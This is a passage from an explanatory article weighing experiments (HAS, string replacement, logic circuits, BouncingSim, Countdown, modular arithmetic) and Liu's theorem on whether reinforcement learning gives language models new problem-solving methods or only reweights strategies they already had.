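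The variables had new names in every problem, so the model couldn't reuse a memorised string. With ⊕ for "exactly one of the two is true", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", these are four of the possible shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Needed during RL? | Correct uses in test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
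| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three shortcuts, the part in brackets is always true or always false, so the model can drop it. The model learned this one kind of operation generally enough to extend it to a case it had never needed in training, but it never used the fourth shortcut, which relies on a different idea.

Here is how the tests stand for these three tasks:

| Test | HAS | String replacement | Logic circuits |
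|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per problem by the model before RL | 128, no successes | 1,024, no successes at the top two levels | 1,024, rare successes |
| Probability of trained solutions before RL | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reading the successes | One final program published | All steps, throughout training | All steps, after training |
| Training seeds | One | Three | No repeats reported |
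| Unseen problems | New strings | New strings and harder levels | New circuits and one new shortcut |
| Internal features | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The string experiment therefore gives stronger evidence of a new method than HAS does. However, its overall score climbed gradually rather than jumping after a long plateau at zero, probably because its training set mixed easy and hard problems.

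### What carries over to other problems

Testing the model on new problems shows whether it learned a method or a collection of answers. The HAS test used only new strings for a familiar template. Sun and colleagues went further with BouncingSim, a set of tasks about polygonal balls that bounce inside larger polygonal containers. The model writes a Python function that calculates where the balls will be at a given time. Depending on the problem family, the ball or the container may rotate, the container may move, or there may be gravity, several containers or several balls.

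They trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 of the simplest problems, 1,000 from each of six families. The base model could already solve some of these, so they used the full-pass reward from the start, without a warm-up. The reward stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to about 0.7 around step 200. Since there were successes from the beginning, amplification is enough to explain the jump. The trained model's scores on other problems are more informative:

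| Test problems | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|
| Same level as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level up) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| Two of the trained skills combined | 60–70% |
| Special periodic motion | Near 0% |

At the training level, this small model did better than much stronger models on some problems. GPT-5 solved only about 30% of the simplest problems with several containers.

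The decline at higher levels suggests that the model didn't learn to write a fully correct simulator. In the gravity family, balls move at 200–400 metres per second in the training problems. In the hard problems, they move at 800–1,000 metres per second in a smaller container with more sides, which causes more collisions but leaves the physics mostly the same. The model's programs are probably approximations that work for a few bounces and then drift.

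The same explanation could apply to the periodic problems, in which the ball moves back and forth in a repeating pattern. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to a need to discover new invariants, quantities that stay constant during the motion. A program that handled every collision correctly would get these cases right without an invariant, though an invariant would offer an elegant solution. The periodic tests also check the ball's position over several cycles, so small errors can build up. These tests are therefore weak evidence about whether RL can produce new ideas.

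The most impressive result is on problems with containers that both rotate and move. Training included containers that did one or the other, but never both. The base model scored near zero on these problems, while the trained model scored 60–70% even though it had never received a reward for solving one.

### Combining known skills

Models have had more trouble combining skills in mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark from several of the same researchers, trained models on two skills separately and then tested them on problems that required both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but almost always failed to combine them. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in code because a programmer can merge two working modules, whereas a mathematics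 problem may need a new line of reasoning to connect two skills.

Other experiments have trained on combinations directly. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught a model what individual string functions do. They then used RL to teach it to apply one function to the output of another, and the model could then handle deeper nestings than it had practised. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the large amount of text this model had already seen may have included similar compositions, so RL may have amplified an existing ability to compose. Their own model's pretraining data rules out that explanation for the string-replacement task.

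*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of the combinations using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Each solution forms a tree. For example, (a + b) × (c + d) splits the numbers evenly between two branches, while a − (b × (c + d)) puts all but one on the right. After RL, models solved games with more numbers than in training and used tree shapes they had not seen there. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and still had trouble with right-heavy trees.

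This may be because the model has to write the first number and operation of a right-leaning expression before it has worked out the rest, so it must plan ahead. Whatever the cause, Park and colleagues show that the number of steps alone doesn't determine how hard a combination is. The relay theory leaves this out because it treats harder problems as simply longer chains of the same step.

Practice on separate skills was enough in BouncingSim but mostly not in *OMEGA*, so it is still unclear when a model also has to practise combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) directly compares training on separate skills with training on combined tasks. It uses data structures because a program can check the final output exactly.

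### Features that appear during training

A new method might also leave traces inside the network. In the sample-difficulty experiment, the researchers looked for these traces with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally responding to one recognisable thing. They trained it on the model at the end of its RL run, then applied it unchanged to 29 earlier checkpoints. They scored each feature by how strongly and selectively it responded to words associated with reasoning. Thirteen features started near zero and rose during training.

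The feature scores do not establish that new reasoning capabilities emerged, although the figure presents them that way. A feature's score can rise because the model writes more sentences of a certain type, even if it could always have written them. Feeding the same text to the base model and the trained model would separate the two explanations. The autoencoder also learned its features from the final model, so it is best at finding the features that model uses.

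The link between features and ability looks even weaker when training sets of different difficulty are compared. Training on easy problems produced 5 features that the other sets did not, medium problems produced 4, and hard problems produced 35. Yet the model trained on hard problems did worse than the one trained on the full set, averaging 30.9% over five mathematics benchmarks compared with 36.7%. Many of the features that hard problems strengthened concerned surface patterns, such as filler words or the letters that label points in geometry.

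The experiment also left out problems on which all attempts failed, so it doesn't test a task with no successes at the start. For HAS, an experimenter could check more specifically whether the base model's activity already encodes the correct state to return to as it writes the branch for a broken match. If the base model encodes the right state but writes the wrong one, RL has mostly trained it to use information it already encoded.

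### The case that RL only reweights

Sceptics can make their case even if the base model rarely solves HAS. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines coverage as the probability that a pretrained model gives to good answers. It argues that coverage is necessary and sufficient for success, both in later training and in sampling many answers and keeping the best. On this view, each update in the HAS run reinforced something the model had just written. The warm-up needed some programs that passed more tests than others, and the next stage needed a few complete solutions. The checker supplied only scores. Sceptics can therefore describe the whole run as moving probability towards texts that the base model could, in principle, already have produced.

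This description is accurate, but it doesn't rule out new procedures. Suppose training goes through five stages. At each stage, the model makes a certain improvement once in 100 attempts, and RL trains the model to make it consistently. Each stage only amplifies something the current model already does. But if the improvements are independent, the base model would make all five in a single attempt only once in 10 billion. No practical number of samples from the base model would reveal the complete method, so it counts as new in the sense used here. RL can therefore reach the finished solution without coverage of it at the start, as long as there is coverage of the next improvement at every stage.

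A better argument for the sceptics is an experiment in which RL had plenty of reward and still found no new method. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic modulo 11 with symbols in place of numbers. Some problems gave a starting value and asked for the result of several operations. Others gave the result and asked for the starting value. The model could reason forward through the operations or backward from the result, and each approach suits one type of problem. Different copies of the model learned one approach or both from worked examples with two to five operations, and then trained with GRPO on problems with six to nine:

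| Approach in the worked examples | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|
| Forward only | About 60% |
| Backward only | About 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | At least 95% |

Before RL, all three copies scored about 80% on the shorter problems. The copy that knew both approaches learned to choose the right one for each problem. Each of the other two improved only on problems that suited the approach it knew and never discovered the other approach, even though it already solved some problems of the other type. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL selects among known strategies and improves them, and they saw no new ones emerge.

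The result held for three seeds, but the conditions made discovering a new strategy unlikely. Imitating one approach for 20 passes through the examples had probably suppressed the alternatives. The RL runs had a KL penalty of 0.05, compared with 0.001 in the string-replacement runs and none in the HAS run. They also lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps, whereas macros didn't begin to spread in the string-replacement experiment until about iteration 5,000. Steps aren't equivalent across such different set-ups, but if Abdulsalam and colleagues had stopped at iteration 1,000, they would probably have reported no new strategies either.

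### A theorem and its exceptions

Liu's theorem from October 2026, in which training only shifts probability within a fixed list of strategies, gives the sceptical view a mathematical form. Each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each problem. If strategy j has probability wⱼ and solves a share fⱼ of the training problems on average, training changes its probability to

wⱼ × exp(τfⱼ) / Z,

where τ is the amount of training and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A strategy that starts at zero stays there.

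The conclusion that every gain on some problems brings a loss on others holds if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, but it may not hold if each is only the best way. In Liu's example, one strategy always solves problem A and solves problem B 90% of the time, and a second always solves B and solves A 90% of the time. A third strategy solves A and B 96% of the time each and always solves problem C, which the first two solve only half the time. Moving probability from the first two strategies to the third in the right proportions raises the success rate on two problems and lowers it on none.

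The further conclusion, that the base model must overtake the trained one at large k, also requires that the hardest problems depend on below-average strategies. Liu names cases where they don't as the exception to the claim that RL cannot push the pass@k curve outwards. For simulations of these cases, the main text reports no crossovers in 400 trials, but the appendix gives a crossover rate of 15%.

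Another possibility fits HAS even better. If one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem, RL can concentrate on it without making any success rate worse. If we treat the strategies as ways of building a program, a state machine with correct fallbacks meets this condition because it solves every HAS puzzle. The theorem therefore allows RL to improve every success rate.

If each complete program instead counts as a separate strategy, each strategy solves essentially one puzzle, as the theorem requires. But programs for strings outside the training set would earn no reward, so training should make them rarer, and the success rate on new strings should fall. In the experiment, the model learned to solve new strings almost perfectly. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt the HAS result under either reading.

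### Do graded rewards or changing curricula escape it?

Liu derives the formula for a binary reward and a fixed set of problems, and the successful HAS runs changed one or the other. Some used a per-test reward during a warm-up, and one trained on REGEX puzzles first. Much of the argument still holds. During a warm-up, the average share of tests passed, gⱼ, replaces fⱼ. After both stages, each strategy's probability has been multiplied by exp(τ₁gⱼ + τ₂fⱼ), apart from rescaling. The formula works the same way for a curriculum, with a different average for each set of problems. In both cases, training still only changes the probabilities of strategies on the model's original list.

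The claim that making some outputs more likely makes others less likely also still holds, because it applies to any shift in probability, whatever caused it. But the prediction that the base model overtakes the trained model at large k no longer follows, because it assumes that strategies for the hardest problems earn less than the average reward. A graded reward or a well-chosen curriculum can give those strategies above-average scores.

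The formula also uses exact averages, as if every group contained infinitely many attempts. A correct strategy, however rare, would then become more common from the first step under the full-pass reward. So the theorem can't explain what the warm-up did for HAS, where groups of 16 failures gave GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

The experiments conflict most with the assumption that each strategy has a fixed chance of success. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that RL on longer problems made the model choose backward reasoning more often and also carry it out more accurately. In the HAS example, both models use a state machine, but only the trained one builds it correctly. Counting "state machine" as one strategy misses this improvement, since the probability of choosing it may hardly have changed. If each possible set of branches instead counts as a separate strategy, the correct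 one was available from the start, but perhaps with a probability too small for it to appear in any practical number of samples.
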